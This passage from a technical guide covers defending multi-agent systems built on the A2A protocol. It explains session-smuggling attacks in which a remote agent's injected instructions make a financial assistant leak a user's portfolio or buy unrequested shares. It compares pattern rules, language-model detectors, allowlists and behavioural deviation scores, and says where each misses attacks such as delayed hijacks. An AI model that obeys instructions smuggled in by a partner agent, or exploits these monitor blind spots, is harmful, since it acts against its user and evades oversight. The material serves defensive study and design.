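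| Authorisation scope amplification | Permission for one step ends up covering others | Confidentiality, integrity | Issue a separate, narrow token for each step |
| Circular delegation deadlock | Agents delegate in a circle and wait for one another | Availability | Limit the length of a chain |
| No timeout from interrupted states | A paused task can wait forever | Availability | Set a time limit on pauses |

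It is surprising that authorisation scope amplification is on the list, because Ghumare reports that the specification already forbids agents from assuming that a credential from one pause covers later messages. Lotfi and colleagues may have included it because they also count a rule as incomplete if it requires an outcome without providing a mechanism to achieve it.

### What each control guarantees

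An agent does not gain these protections just by using A2A. *A2ASecBench*, a security benchmark for A2A systems, includes attacks that consistently got past the default safeguards in the project's official travel, healthcare and finance demonstrations. Demonstrations usually have lighter protection than production systems, but developers often start from them.

**TLS** encrypts a connection and lets the client check which server it is connected to. The specification requires production systems to encrypt their connections but only recommends that clients validate the server's certificate. A client that skips this validation encrypts its traffic but can't be sure which server receives it.

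**A signed Agent Card** shows that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists shadowing, in which an attacker imitates a legitimate agent, among the risks of A2A. In the version Ghumare describes, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, and a signature check exposes the change. But the attacker can sign the altered card with a new key, and the check will pass if the client downloads the key from an address given in the card.

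The signature on a card does not cover the messages that follow, so Unit 42 overstates what signed cards do when it says that they and similar credentials create a tamper-evident record of all interactions. A valid signature also doesn't make the card's address safe to contact. The other half of amit-raut's report was about clients that send requests to any address in a card, including addresses inside their own company's network. A contributor to the project replied that agents may legitimately run at internal addresses, so each developer has to decide which ones to allow.

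**Restricted tokens** limit what an attacker can do after stealing one. Anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it. A narrow scope limits a token to certain actions, such as reading news, and an audience restriction limits it to one server. Sender binding ties a token to the holder's private key. With DPoP, a standard for sender binding, the holder signs a fresh proof for every request, and the server rejects a token that arrives without one. If the news archive's token is bound to the data vendor's key, the research assistant can copy the token but can't use it. Mutual TLS gives the same protection by binding the token to the holder's certificate. Neither method helps if the attacker also steals the key or controls the agent that holds it.

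**An ownership check** keeps other clients out of a conversation. It places no limits on what the two legitimate participants write to each other.

### Why an authenticated agent can still smuggle instructions

Suppose the financial assistant and the research assistant use all of these controls. The server's certificate is valid, and the card's signature matches a key on the client's list. The token allows the financial assistant only to request news, and the context belongs to the financial assistant. The research assistant then sends the "processing requirements" from Unit 42's second demonstration, and the financial assistant buys ten shares. Every check passes because the message came from the research assistant as part of a legitimate conversation.

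Even the narrow token doesn't prevent the purchase, because it only limits what the financial assistant may request from the research assistant. The financial assistant buys the shares with its own tool, using permissions the user granted for other occasions, and sends no A2A request to do so. The restriction therefore has to be in the financial assistant's own program, which could, for example, withhold the share-buying tool while the assistant handles a request for news. The confirmation that Unit 42 recommends for sensitive actions should appear in a fixed part of the interface or as a push notification, so that the language model can't influence the question.

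A signed history of delegation has a similar limit when one agent relays an instruction that it found in a document. The history would correctly list the user who started the task and each agent that handled it, but not the document's author, who never logged in. Investigators could follow the chain back to the agent that read the document, which is a real improvement, but the second agent would still receive a harmful task with valid credentials.

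### Whether A2A is vulnerable

Unit 42 stated that its attack reveals no vulnerability in A2A, whereas Lotfi and colleagues report eleven. The two claims are compatible because they concern different failures. Session smuggling exploits a client agent's trust in the content of its partner's messages. The eleven vulnerabilities come from missing rules about who may do what, and would remain even if language models resisted every injected instruction. For instance, client B could obtain client A's plans simply by asking for them.

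Members of the A2A project have questioned whether the missing rule on contexts is a flaw. The contributor who answered amit-raut wrote that the protocol does not require a context to belong to a single user, and that authorising access to a context is entirely up to the agent's developer. In April, a project member added that the Python kit doesn't use the context identifier to store or fetch data. It passes the identifier to the developer's code with the authenticated user's details, so the developer has the information needed for a check. While looking into the report, that member had corrected "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample code.

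Lotfi and colleagues reject this defence in advance, because their method does not accept a vague delegation to developers as a deliberate design choice. The project members are right that a careful developer can build a safe agent under the current rules, but a careless developer's unsafe agent can comply just as fully, and a partner can't tell the two apart from the Agent Card. That favours a rule in the specification, with an exception for contexts that several clients share on purpose.

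Lotfi and colleagues published their findings months after the exchange with amit-raut. They reported the two findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss, to the project's maintainers, along with proposed repairs. A2A's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but Lotfi and colleagues don't describe the response or report that the committee has adopted a change.

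An operator should therefore check the current text of the specification, especially the sections on context identifiers (3.4.1) and authorisation (13.1), and then test the agents themselves. The operator can check context ownership with two test accounts, using the first to give the remote agent a harmless made-up fact and the second to ask about it with the first account's context identifier. A correct server refuses the second request. If the agent reveals the fact, it is sharing memory between clients, whichever version of A2A it supports.

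## Filtering messages by rule and what it misses

In Unit 42's second demonstration, the research assistant's false "processing requirements" led the financial assistant to buy shares that nobody had asked for. A rule written in advance could have stopped this by inspecting either the message before the financial assistant's model read it or the share-buying call before the program carried it out. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, describes a defence with a layer at each of these points. The first layer searches the text for suspicious phrases, such as requests to reveal hidden prompts, and can raise a signal but can't block a tool. The second layer applies fixed rules to the tool's name, its arguments, any signals from the text search and the state of the session.

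An operator writing a rule on wording has to anticipate how an attacker will phrase an instruction, whereas writing a rule on permitted actions means listing what the agent needs for its job, which the operator is much more likely to know. Evidence that wording rules fail is therefore weak evidence against action rules.

### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | What it checks | Good for | Main weakness |
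|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Words or character sequences in a message | Known attack phrases, names of sensitive files | New wording; harmless messages that quote an attack |
| Schema | Whether a message or tool call has the right fields and types of value | Malformed calls, unexpected extra fields | Harmful values in the correct form |
| Allowlist | Whether a tool, recipient, web domain or file is on an approved list | Actions that a task never needs | Misuse of something on the list |
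| Rate limit | How many messages, calls or approval requests arrive in a period | Bursts of messages, floods of approval requests | Attacks that need only one message |

All four are fast and always give the same verdict on the same input, and an investigator can trace each block to a named rule. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that an operator who relies on a model to recognise attacks must measure its performance again for each new model. With a fixed rule on actions, the operator instead checks that the policy is right and that the code applies it correctly.

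The same paper recommends a rate limit on requests for human approval. Asking a person to confirm sensitive actions only works if they read each request, and a compromised agent that asks fifty times may eventually get one approved without a careful reading.

### A test on 1,000 messages

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compares text patterns and language models as ways to detect suspicious messages, testing both on the same messages. The Sentinel Agent is a separate program that reads a copy of every message on a shared channel and reports suspicious ones to a coordinator, which can cut off the sender. In this study, three agents used the channel to plan a trip.

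The language model Grok 4.7 wrote 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages for the test. The attacks comprised 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 hallucinations (mostly false or unsupported claims), 50 cases of tool abuse and 50 identity attacks. The harmless messages were deliberately difficult and included authorised data exports and messages that quoted an attack. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 messages as attack or harmless, and each agreed with the intended label on at least 98.

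The rules were four text patterns that matched attempts to override earlier instructions or switch off safety features, words for passwords and other credentials, and names of sensitive files. They were compared with two language models small enough to run on a laptop, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B. Each model gave every message five risk scores between 0 and 1, one for each family of attack. The Sentinel flagged a message if the score for prompt injection reached 0.70 or any other score reached 0.50.

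The four patterns flagged 130 attacks (26%) and 50 harmless messages (10%), for an F1 of 0.38. Gemma 4 flagged 419 attacks (83.8%) and 57 harmless messages (11.4%), for an F1 of 0.86. The model found more than three times as many attacks as the patterns did, at nearly the same false-positive rate.

Gemma 4 found all 100 attempts to extract data, 47 of the 50 cases of tool abuse, 44 of the 50 identity attacks and 160 of the 200 prompt injections. It did worst on hallucinations, finding 68 of 100, because it had to check each claim without looking anything up. The patterns found no hallucinations and no tool abuse. A defender concerned only with hijacking could leave out the hallucinations, which raises recall to 88% for Gemma 4 and to about a third for the patterns.

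The patterns scored low partly because of how the test was designed. They caught 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 medium or hard ones, but the difficulty levels largely reflect whether a message contains the phrases the patterns target. The tool-abuse messages also deliberately avoid all of those phrases. All 50 false alarms came from harmless messages that contained a targeted phrase, and ordinary traffic may contain fewer such messages. Gemma 4's recall also fell with difficulty, from 100% on easy attacks to 79% on medium and 69% on hard ones. These figures may be too high, since text written by one language model may be easier for another to classify than text written by a person.

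### Combining rules with a language model

The simplest way to combine detectors is a logical OR, which flags a message if any detector does. Adding the patterns to Gemma 4 this way produced 27 more false alarms and caught no more attacks, because Gemma 4 had already caught every attack the patterns could. Qwen3 flagged messages less readily and missed 150 of the 200 prompt injections on its own, so adding the patterns caught more attacks. However, it also added four times as many false alarms as Qwen3 had raised alone.

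Requiring both the patterns and the model to flag a message failed for the opposite reason. This kept only 130 of Gemma 4's 419 detections, because the patterns had matched no medium or hard attacks.

Gosmar and Dahl also tried a cascade. The two most specific patterns, for sensitive file names and attempts to switch off safety features, could flag a message on their own, and the model classified the rest. With Gemma 4, the cascade produced the same totals as the model alone, but the patterns flagged 89 messages that the model no longer had to process.

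| Detector | Attacks flagged (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text patterns | 130 | 50 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 alone | 419 | 57 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4, logical OR | 419 | 84 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4, cascade | 419 | 57 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 alone | 217 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, logical OR | 276 | 58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, cascade | 232 | 23 | 0.61 |

The logical OR rows also include a behavioural check that looks for bursts and repetition. It made no difference to Gemma 4's results.

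For Qwen3, the choice of thresholds mattered more than any combination. Gosmar and Dahl split the messages into two halves, used one half to find the thresholds that gave the best F1, and tested them on the other. Qwen3's recall rose from 39.7% to 68.9% and its F1 from 0.56 to 0.80, while its false-positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. Qwen3 had already scored many of the missed attacks higher than most harmless messages, but below the shared thresholds. Gemma 4's F1 barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.8% to 13.9%. An operator whose traffic is almost all harmless might prefer the recalibrated Qwen3, which missed more attacks than Gemma 4 but raised less than a third as many false alarms.

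Speed is the strongest argument for keeping some rules. The text patterns took no more than 0.035 milliseconds for 95% of messages. On the same laptop, Gemma 4 took an average of 9.5 seconds per message and Qwen3 took 5.6 seconds. That is too slow for a filter that holds every message until it reaches a verdict. A monitor that reads copies can work with the delay, but it raises alarms only after delivery, when the financial assistant may already have bought the shares. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but a model would still be far slower than a text pattern.

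### Repeated questions

The behavioural check looks for attacks spread over several messages by comparing each message with earlier ones from the same sender. It flags more than eight messages within ten seconds, a phrase that also appears in at least two of the sender's earlier messages, and a message far longer than the sender's usual ones.

Nearly every conversation in the main test consisted of one message, so Gosmar and Dahl built a second set of 100 conversations with 7 to 12 turns each. Half contained an attack. The behavioural check found 40 of the 50 attacks, including every case of repeated probing, every burst and every gradual escalation, but missed all ten in which the sender's identity changed partway through. The text patterns missed the probing and the bursts but found the 13 escalations and the ten identity changes, so the two methods together found all 50 attacks.

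They also flagged half of the harmless conversations. All 25 false alarms came from the behavioural check, which flagged every conversation in which an agent had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. The check measures repetition, not content, so it can't distinguish an agent that needs a missing date from one that is probing for a password. This is a serious problem for A2A, where a remote agent may pause a task to ask for more information any number of times. Gosmar and Dahl suggest passing the result to a language model or the coordinator as one piece of evidence, but they did not run either language model on these conversations and so have not shown that a model would tell the two cases apart.

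### Identical actions with different purposes

Longer lists of patterns catch more known attacks, but some attacks contain nothing distinctive to match. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) divides dangerous actions into lexical and semantic threats. A lexical threat contains a recognisable pattern, such as a command that deletes an entire disk. A semantic threat looks like a legitimate action and differs only in its purpose, destination or content. For example, an agent may read a stored password to repair a failing program, and a hijacked agent may issue the same command to steal the password. A rule that checks only the command cannot block the theft without also blocking the repair.

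An allowlist of approved destinations can also miss stolen data. A company may allow its agents to upload finished software to a particular storage service. If an attacker has an account on the same service, a hijacked agent can send stolen passwords to that account, and the allowlist will permit the upload.

Yang tested whether writing more rules would overcome the problem. AgentTrust checks an agent's actions before they run, and it began with 170 rules. Yang studied a set of development examples, wrote additional rules for cloud services and software deployment, and tested them on 189 other actions. The possible verdicts were allow, warn, block and send for review, and only an exact match with the right one counted as correct.

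The new rules raised accuracy from 48% to 56%. They helped most with access to cloud accounts and secrets, where accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. Accuracy did not change for databases (29%), software packages (50%) or monitoring tools (59%). Claude Opus 4.8, judging the same actions, reached 85% overall and 86%, 80% and 78% in those three categories, respectively.

Yang concludes that no number of rules can catch semantic threats. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because two categories that Yang's results table labels as semantic improved with the new rules: network traffic (from 52% to 65%) and automated software builds (from 36% to 48%). The categories average about 24 actions each, so one action can move a result by about four points. The added rules also reduced the share of dangerous actions that ran, with or without a warning, from 52.9% to 33.3%, while the false-positive rate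 stayed at 22.4%. That is a useful gain, but a filter that still lets through a third of dangerous actions needs other defenses alongside it.

If the theft and the repair use the same characters, a language model that sees only the command can't distinguish them either. It also needs information about the agent's task and what happened earlier. A rule can use that information too, if the surrounding program supplies it. The financial assistant's order for ten shares looks the same whether or not the user requested it, but the order is out of place if the user asked only for news.

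### Hijacks with few surface signs

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) looked for surface signs across whole traces instead of single messages or actions. Their benchmark contains 12,536 synthetic traces of agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each of the 71,024 steps is labeled as serving the user, delivering an injection that worked, delivering one that the agent resisted, or serving the attacker.

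The attacks take three forms. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent follows the attacker for one or two steps and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues normally after reading the injection, takes one harmful step later, and then resumes normal behavior. The benchmark also includes 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted and 1,500 harmless traces designed to look suspicious.

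For a simple baseline, Pinjari and Saint-Germain reduced each trace to six features:

- the number of steps
- the number of recipients outside the user's known contacts and their organisations
- whether there was any such recipient
- whether there was an outside web address
- the number of calls to tools with names such as "send" or "delete"
- the number of different suspicious terms from a list of 26

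Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learned a weight for each feature. The baseline is therefore more flexible than a handwritten rule but relies on the same kind of evidence.

The baseline flagged 460 of the 831 attacked traces in the test set, or 55.4%. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks but only 23.1% of delayed ones and 8.2% of partial ones. It also flagged 10.5% of the ordinary harmless traces, 11.6% of the suspicious-looking harmless traces and 18.7% of the resisted attacks. The traces are synthetic and often repeat the same phrases, so the exact rates may not carry over to real agents.

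Suspicious words were a particularly poor sign of an attack. A filter that flagged every trace containing at least one term from the list would have caught 71.0% of successful attacks, but it would also have flagged 97.3% of the harmless traces designed to look suspicious.

A language model can make the same mistake. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used Llama 3.3 70B to review the quality of the traces it had generated. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless look-alikes for suspicious content and marked some as needing a malicious label.

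Partial and delayed hijacks are hard for this baseline to detect because it adds up evidence over the whole trace, where one harmful step counts for little among several normal ones. Checking each action as it happens avoids this problem, but the check must still test for something the attacks actually do. An allowlist of recipients, for example, could have caught little more than half of the attacks, because only 53.7% of the attacked traces contained an outside recipient.

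Developers can also train a filter on examples of injected text instead of writing the patterns by hand. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) retested such filters on two benchmarks for agents. Four caught more than half of the injections on each benchmark with few false alarms, and the two built specifically for outside content that reaches agents caught more than 70%. The researchers warn that an attacker who knows the filter would lower these rates. They advise operators to measure false alarms on their own agents' tool outputs, because a filter that works well on ordinary prose may wrongly flag text in the formats that tools return. They also recommend using the filters alongside limits on what the agent can do.

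### Limiting what the agent may do

A ban on trading during a news task would have stopped the unrequested share purchase with no need to inspect the research assistant's messages. The ban works in any language and over any number of turns, even when the language model follows the attacker's instruction, because the program blocks the call.

For an assistant with a few fixed jobs, the operator can write the lists by hand. *ClawGuard* (2026) has a language model write them for each new task. The model reads only the system's instructions and the user's request, then lists the web domains, files and tools the task needs and the actions the user must confirm. If it writes the list before the remote agent sends anything, an instruction hidden in that agent's messages can't widen it. The model may still permit too much or too little.

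An allowlist of tools isn't enough when the task involves trading, because the attacker may try to change which shares the agent buys. *ROPE* (2026) addresses this by recording where each piece of text came from. Before any call that changes something, fixed code checks whether each sensitive value comes from a source the task allows. For example, a rule could accept a company's name from the user's request but not from the research assistant's message.

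ROPE lets read-only calls pass without a check. In A2A, a request for news looks like a read-only call, but every message to a remote agent also sends text out of the system, which is how the private data left in Unit 42's first demonstration. An operator applying ROPE's idea to A2A should therefore check messages to outside agents.

*CapLite* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. A language model given only the user's request and the tool descriptions first commits to a list of actions that will change something. Nothing the agent reads later can add to the list or reorder it. Before each action, fixed code checks that the arguments match the tool's schema and that sensitive values match the user's request exactly. An audit of 25,452 test runs found no action that broke the policy, which confirms that the code enforced its rules but can't show that the rules prevent every kind of harm.

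Strict rules also block legitimate work. A user might ask the financial assistant to buy shares in whichever company the briefing rates highest. If the rule accepts company names only from the user, the purchase fails. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested a three-layer defence whose last layer is a language model that judges unclear cases, and compared two versions of the first layer. With a rule-based first layer, the whole defence blocked 95.3% of attacks and preserved 89.3% of legitimate use. With a first layer trained on examples, it blocked 96.8% and preserved 96.4%. The rule-based version therefore blocked about three times as much legitimate use (10.7% compared with 3.6%).

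The trading ban would not have prevented the data leak in the first demonstration. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends closing all outbound channels once an agent has read confidential data. Because the user's portfolio was already in the conversation, this rule would have blocked both the leak and the request for a briefing. An operator could instead use a schema that lets the financial assistant send only a topic, a region and a date range. This schema has no obvious place for the portfolio or the list of tools, but it also prevents the assistant from answering an unexpected but reasonable question in its own words.

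A list of permitted actions cannot stop false information from leading to a permitted action. Suppose the user has authorised the financial assistant to sell a holding if bad news appears, and the research assistant invents some. The sale goes through because the partner, the tool and the number of shares all satisfy the rules.

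## Building a baseline and scoring deviation

A behavioural baseline can help detect attacks that the operator didn't predict, unlike a rule, which only covers what its author expected. The operator estimates from past traces what an agent normally does, then gives each new session a deviation score for how far it departs from that. This can only detect an attack that changes something the baseline measures.

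Security teams first applied this idea to human users. In a 1980 technical report, James Anderson observed that departures from a user's established patterns can reveal an intruder. Dorothy Denning developed this observation into a general intrusion-detection model in 1987. The system keeps a historical profile of each user, matches each new audit-log entry to the right profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile when necessary. It uses separate rules to detect known misuse. NIDES, a later system from the research institute SRI, learned profiles for individual users, groups, remote hosts and the whole system, and stored each one as a summary to save space.

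Agents act through a limited set of tools, and a program can log every call, which makes them easier to profile than people in some ways. They are also harder to profile because a language model may take a different route to the same goal each time, and an operator can change an agent's behaviour overnight by replacing its model.

### Choosing the unit

The operator first has to decide which behaviour the baseline describes. The financial assistant buys shares for users every day, so an unrequested purchase looks ordinary if a single baseline covers everything it does. The same purchase stands out if the operator builds a separate baseline for news requests.

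A baseline can describe one agent, a role (all research assistants, whoever runs them), a pair of agents, a type of task, or a combination of these. Narrower baselines make attacks easier to see but leave less history for each estimate. An assistant with 5,000 sessions a month, 20 partners and 10 types of task averages only 25 sessions a month for each combination of partner and task type. For session smuggling, a sensible choice is to combine the pair and the type of task, and to use the role instead of the pair where the pair has too little history.

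Some attacks may be detectable only across a group of agents. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked one of six cooperating agents through a tool and compared numerical summaries of the agents' states with those from a normal run. No single agent's state differed by more than 3%, but the combined state of the group differed by 51.78%. This was one small pilot, and the size of the gap depends on how the researchers combined the states, but it is still a reason to keep a coarse baseline for the whole group alongside the narrower ones.

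### Placing the monitor

Gosmar and Dahl describe three places for a monitor, which an operator can combine. The table applies them to an A2A client.

| Placement | What it can record | Can it block? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the agent (sidecar) | The agent's messages, and its tool calls if the agent's program routes them through the monitor | Yes | One monitor for every agent |
| Gateway | Messages that cross the gateway | Yes, but only messages | Delay, and a single point of failure |
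| Listener | Copies of messages or traces | No | Alerts arrive after delivery |

For detecting session smuggling, a monitor beside the client agent avoids two problems with a gateway between the two companies. The gateway could count the messages in Unit 42's first demonstration, but it would not record the purchase in the second, because the financial assistant made it with its own tool. The gateway also has to decrypt the traffic, which gives an attacker a place to alter messages.

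A listener is suited to detecting patterns that span several agents. Gosmar and Dahl designed theirs for a shared channel that every agent can read. A2A connections run between pairs of agents, so each agent or gateway would have to send the listener a copy of its messages.

A monitor should be able to calculate simple deviation scores before it lets a message or tool call through, without adding much delay. Gosmar and Dahl cite measurements on a related protocol in which each handoff added about 7.2 milliseconds, or 0.11% of the total running time, so the delay from a monitor depends mostly on the method it runs. Their own behavioural check, which only counts and compares, took no more than 0.060 milliseconds for 95% of messages, and simple deviation scores should be similarly fast.

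A monitor that crashes can leave an agent unprotected without anyone noticing, so Gosmar and Dahl recommend that monitors report their own state as well as the agents' behaviour.

### Recording the trace and selecting features

*TraceAegis* (2025) uses the sequence of an agent's tool calls as its record. It looks for two kinds of anomaly: calls in an order that the workflow doesn't allow, and calls whose contents don't fit together. A client agent using A2A needs a fuller record:

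- the user's request and the type of task
- every message to and from the remote agent, with its time, sender, and task and context identifiers
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- the version of the Agent Card that the model read
- the versions of the model, its system instructions and its list of tools
- any approval that a person gave

The version numbers let an investigator tell whether a change in behaviour came from an update or an attack. The record also contains private data, so it needs the same protection as the conversations.

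A feature is a quantity that the monitor calculates from the trace, such as the number of messages. *Agent Drift* (2026) measures tool use by comparing how often an agent calls each tool in successive periods, counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of calls into another, and comparing the argument values that the agent gives each tool. Comparing argument values could catch a transfer to a strange address through a tool the agent uses all the time.

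Counts and tool names are metadata, which describes the traffic but not its content. How much they reveal depends on the attack. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on labelled sessions from a set of 80 tasks. A classifier given only the tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of its arguments and the length of its response reached an AUROC of 0.64. Replacing these features with embeddings of the arguments and responses, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, raised the AUROC to 0.89.

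The data limit what this comparison shows in two ways. First, the attacks manipulated the arguments or results of tool calls, and 81.9% of them manipulated both, so they left little trace in the metadata. Session smuggling, by contrast, adds messages or an extra tool call, which metadata does record. Second, the harmless sessions came from eight language models but the attacked ones all came from GLM-4-Flash, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that model's habits.

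A defender can reasonably begin with features that count messages and calls, since they are easy to compute and explain. Detecting altered messages and falsified results requires features that describe content.

### Collecting clean history and setting a threshold

Clean history means past sessions that the operator has good reason to believe were harmless. They can come from test runs with trusted partners or from real traffic that someone has reviewed. Test runs are safer but usually too orderly. If they contain no confused users, failed searches or busy days, the monitor will later flag these as deviations.

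The operator should use one part of the history to estimate the baseline and another to set the threshold. A baseline fits the sessions it came from better than it fits new ones, so a threshold set on those sessions would be too low and would cause false alarms. Gosmar and Dahl also split their data in half when they recalibrated their language models, and they kept each conversation within one half.

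Keeping training and test conversations separate may not be enough if both sets contain the same tasks. When Zavrak split sessions at random, tasks appeared in both sets, and the metadata classifier scored an AUROC of 0.898. With separate tasks, the AUROC fell to 0.640, because the classifier had been recognising tasks by the tools they use. An operator who expects new types of task should therefore hold out some entire task types when setting a threshold.

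The simplest way to set the alarm threshold is to rank the scores of harmless sessions. If the operator has 1,000 harmless sessions and accepts false alarms on 1% of them, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. If the operator uses several scores, their combined false alarms must stay within that 1%. Four scores that each flag 1% of harmless sessions will together flag between 1% and 4%, depending on how often they flag the same sessions.

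### Message counts and the robust z-score

A robust z-score expresses how far a count lies from its usual value, in units of its usual variation:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between past values and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Shi and colleagues use harmless runs to set each threshold at the median plus a chosen multiple of 1.4826 × MAD.

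Suppose that ordinary requests for news produce a median of 2 log rows between the request and the reply, with a MAD of 1. These baseline numbers are invented, but the row counts for the attacks come from Unit 42's logs. The first demonstration, the data leak, had 17 rows:

z = (17 − 2) / (1.4826 × 1) = 10.1

The second, the share purchase, had 4 rows:

z = (4 − 2) / (1.4826 × 1) = 1.35

At a threshold of 3, the monitor flags the leak and misses the purchase. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 would catch both, but it would also flag every harmless session with four rows, which might contain just one extra question and answer.

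Because row counts are whole numbers and don't follow a normal distribution, the threshold of 3 has no guaranteed false-positive rate, so the operator has to measure the rate on the held-back sessions. If more than half of past sessions have exactly the same count, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. Shi and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant to the MAD. For row counts, a minimum MAD of one row works better, because a tiny constant would give a single extra row an enormous score.

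### Tool calls and surprise

The surprise of a tool call is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprise = −log₂ p

With a base-2 logarithm, the score is in bits. A call with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) calls this quantity self-information and discusses it for the individual tokens a language model produces.

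The monitor estimates the probability from past calls in the same situation. A tool that the agent has never used there would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. Add-one smoothing prevents this by adding one imaginary call for every possible tool:

p = (past calls to this tool + 1) / (all past calls + number of possible tools)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant has ten tools and the baseline contains 500 calls that the financial assistant made after requests for news, none of which was a purchase. The probability of a purchase is (0 + 1) / (500 + 10) = 1/510, so its surprise is log₂ 510, or 9.0 bits. A tool that accounts for 300 of the 500 calls scores 0.76 bits. The purchase that the row count missed therefore stands out, and the monitor can calculate its surprise before the program places the order.

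Nine bits is also the highest score this baseline can produce, and every tool the assistant has never used in the situation receives it. A first call to a currency converter would get the same score as the purchase. *Beyond Entropy* similarly criticizes self-information for not distinguishing between the roles different tokens play. A defender can correct for this by weighting each tool by the harm it could do.

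A session with several calls needs one score. Adding up the surprises of its calls penalises long sessions, and averaging them hides one strange call among many normal ones. Taking the highest value avoids both problems. This works for the purchase but not for the leak, because the leak consisted of ordinary calls to a usual partner.

### The mix of tools and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Surprise applies to one call at a time. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares an agent's whole mix of tools, P, with the mix in a new session, Q. It first calculates the average of the two, M = (P + Q) / 2, and then measures how far each lies from that average:

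JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ M), is the sum over all tools of p × log₂(p / m), where p and m are the tool's shares in P and M. A tool with a share of zero in P adds nothing to the sum.

Kullback-Leibler divergence could compare P and Q directly, but it becomes infinite when a session uses a tool that the baseline doesn't contain. *Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence for this reason in an unrelated field. The average M includes every tool in either distribution, so the calculation never divides by zero. The measure is still sensitive to new tools. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) prefers the closely related Jensen-Shannon distance because a category that is common in one distribution and missing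 from the other adds a large penalty.

As an invented example, suppose four tools have normal shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and a new session has shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The fourth tool buys stock. Averaging the two sets of shares gives 0.45, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.15.

- KL(P ‖ M) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.45) = 0.249
- KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.45) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.15) = 0.125
- JS(P, Q) = (0.249 + 0.125) / 2 = 0.187 bits

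The second and third tools drop out because their shares didn't change.

Whether 0.187 is high depends on the length of the session. A session with one tool call uses only one tool, so it can't match a baseline that mixes three. Even if the call is to the most common tool, the divergence is 0.236 bits, which is higher than the suspicious session's score. A harmless session with four calls has about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of using only that tool and getting the same score. The monitor should therefore combine several short sessions before comparing them with the baseline, or compare each session with harmless ones of similar length.

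But combining sessions hides single actions. If one purchase replaces a call to the most common tool in a group of ten calls, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.053 bits. This measure is better for detecting a lasting change in what an agent does.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated such a change in an agent with six tools over 300 steps, using the first 50 as the reference. The share of two safe reading tools fell from 72% to 26%, while the share of two riskier tools for writing and sending rose from 20% to 70%. Each action was individually permitted, so the rules raised no alarm. The reported divergence from the reference rose from 0.150 in the first 50 steps to 0.243 in the last 50.

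The 0.150 is odd, because comparing the reference with itself should give zero. Fernandez may have calculated the score over shorter stretches, which would add the noise that affects short sessions. Calculating the score directly from the published tool shares gives about 0.22 bits between the first and last segments. On the reported figures, an alarm level would have to be between 0.150 and 0.243, which leaves little room for ordinary variation.

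Fernandez also proves that no rule judging each action by itself can determine whether an agent's overall behaviour still matches what its operator approved. Fernandez claims that every practical enforcement system known to the author judges actions this way, but that goes too far, because some filters also take the state of the session into account. In the experiments, the measure detected drift between 9 and 258 steps after it began. The upper end of that range is far too slow to stop a single unwanted purchase.

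Thresholds for this score don't transfer well. *Qualixar OS* (2026) monitors language models that grade other agents' work, and it suspends a grader when the divergence between its old and new scores exceeds 0.877. This value comes from an earlier framework, which calibrated it on 18,000 sessions. Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 1 when measured in bits, so only an almost complete change of behaviour would exceed 0.877. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.693, so the score could never reach the threshold. The example above, at 0.187 bits, would go undetected in either case.

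### Small excesses and the cumulative sum

A partner that asks slightly too much in every session may never reach the threshold in any one of them. A cumulative sum adds up the small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the deviation score of session t, such as its robust z-score, and k is an allowance for normal variation. The sum starts at zero, rises when a session scores above k, and falls when one scores below k. It can't go below zero, which prevents a long quiet period from making the sum so negative that it would hide a later attack.

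Suppose every session with a particular partner scores 0.8, which corresponds to an average of about 3.2 log rows instead of 2. With k = 0.5, the sum rises by 0.3 each session. It first passes an alarm level of 4 after the fourteenth session, when it reaches 4.2, even though no session came near the individual threshold of 3.

Repeating the share purchase in consecutive sessions would trigger the alarm sooner. Each session with four rows scores 1.35 and adds 0.85, so the sum reaches 4.25 in the fifth session. By then the financial assistant would have bought 50 unwanted shares. The cumulative sum helps identify a problematic partner, but it can't prevent the first purchases.

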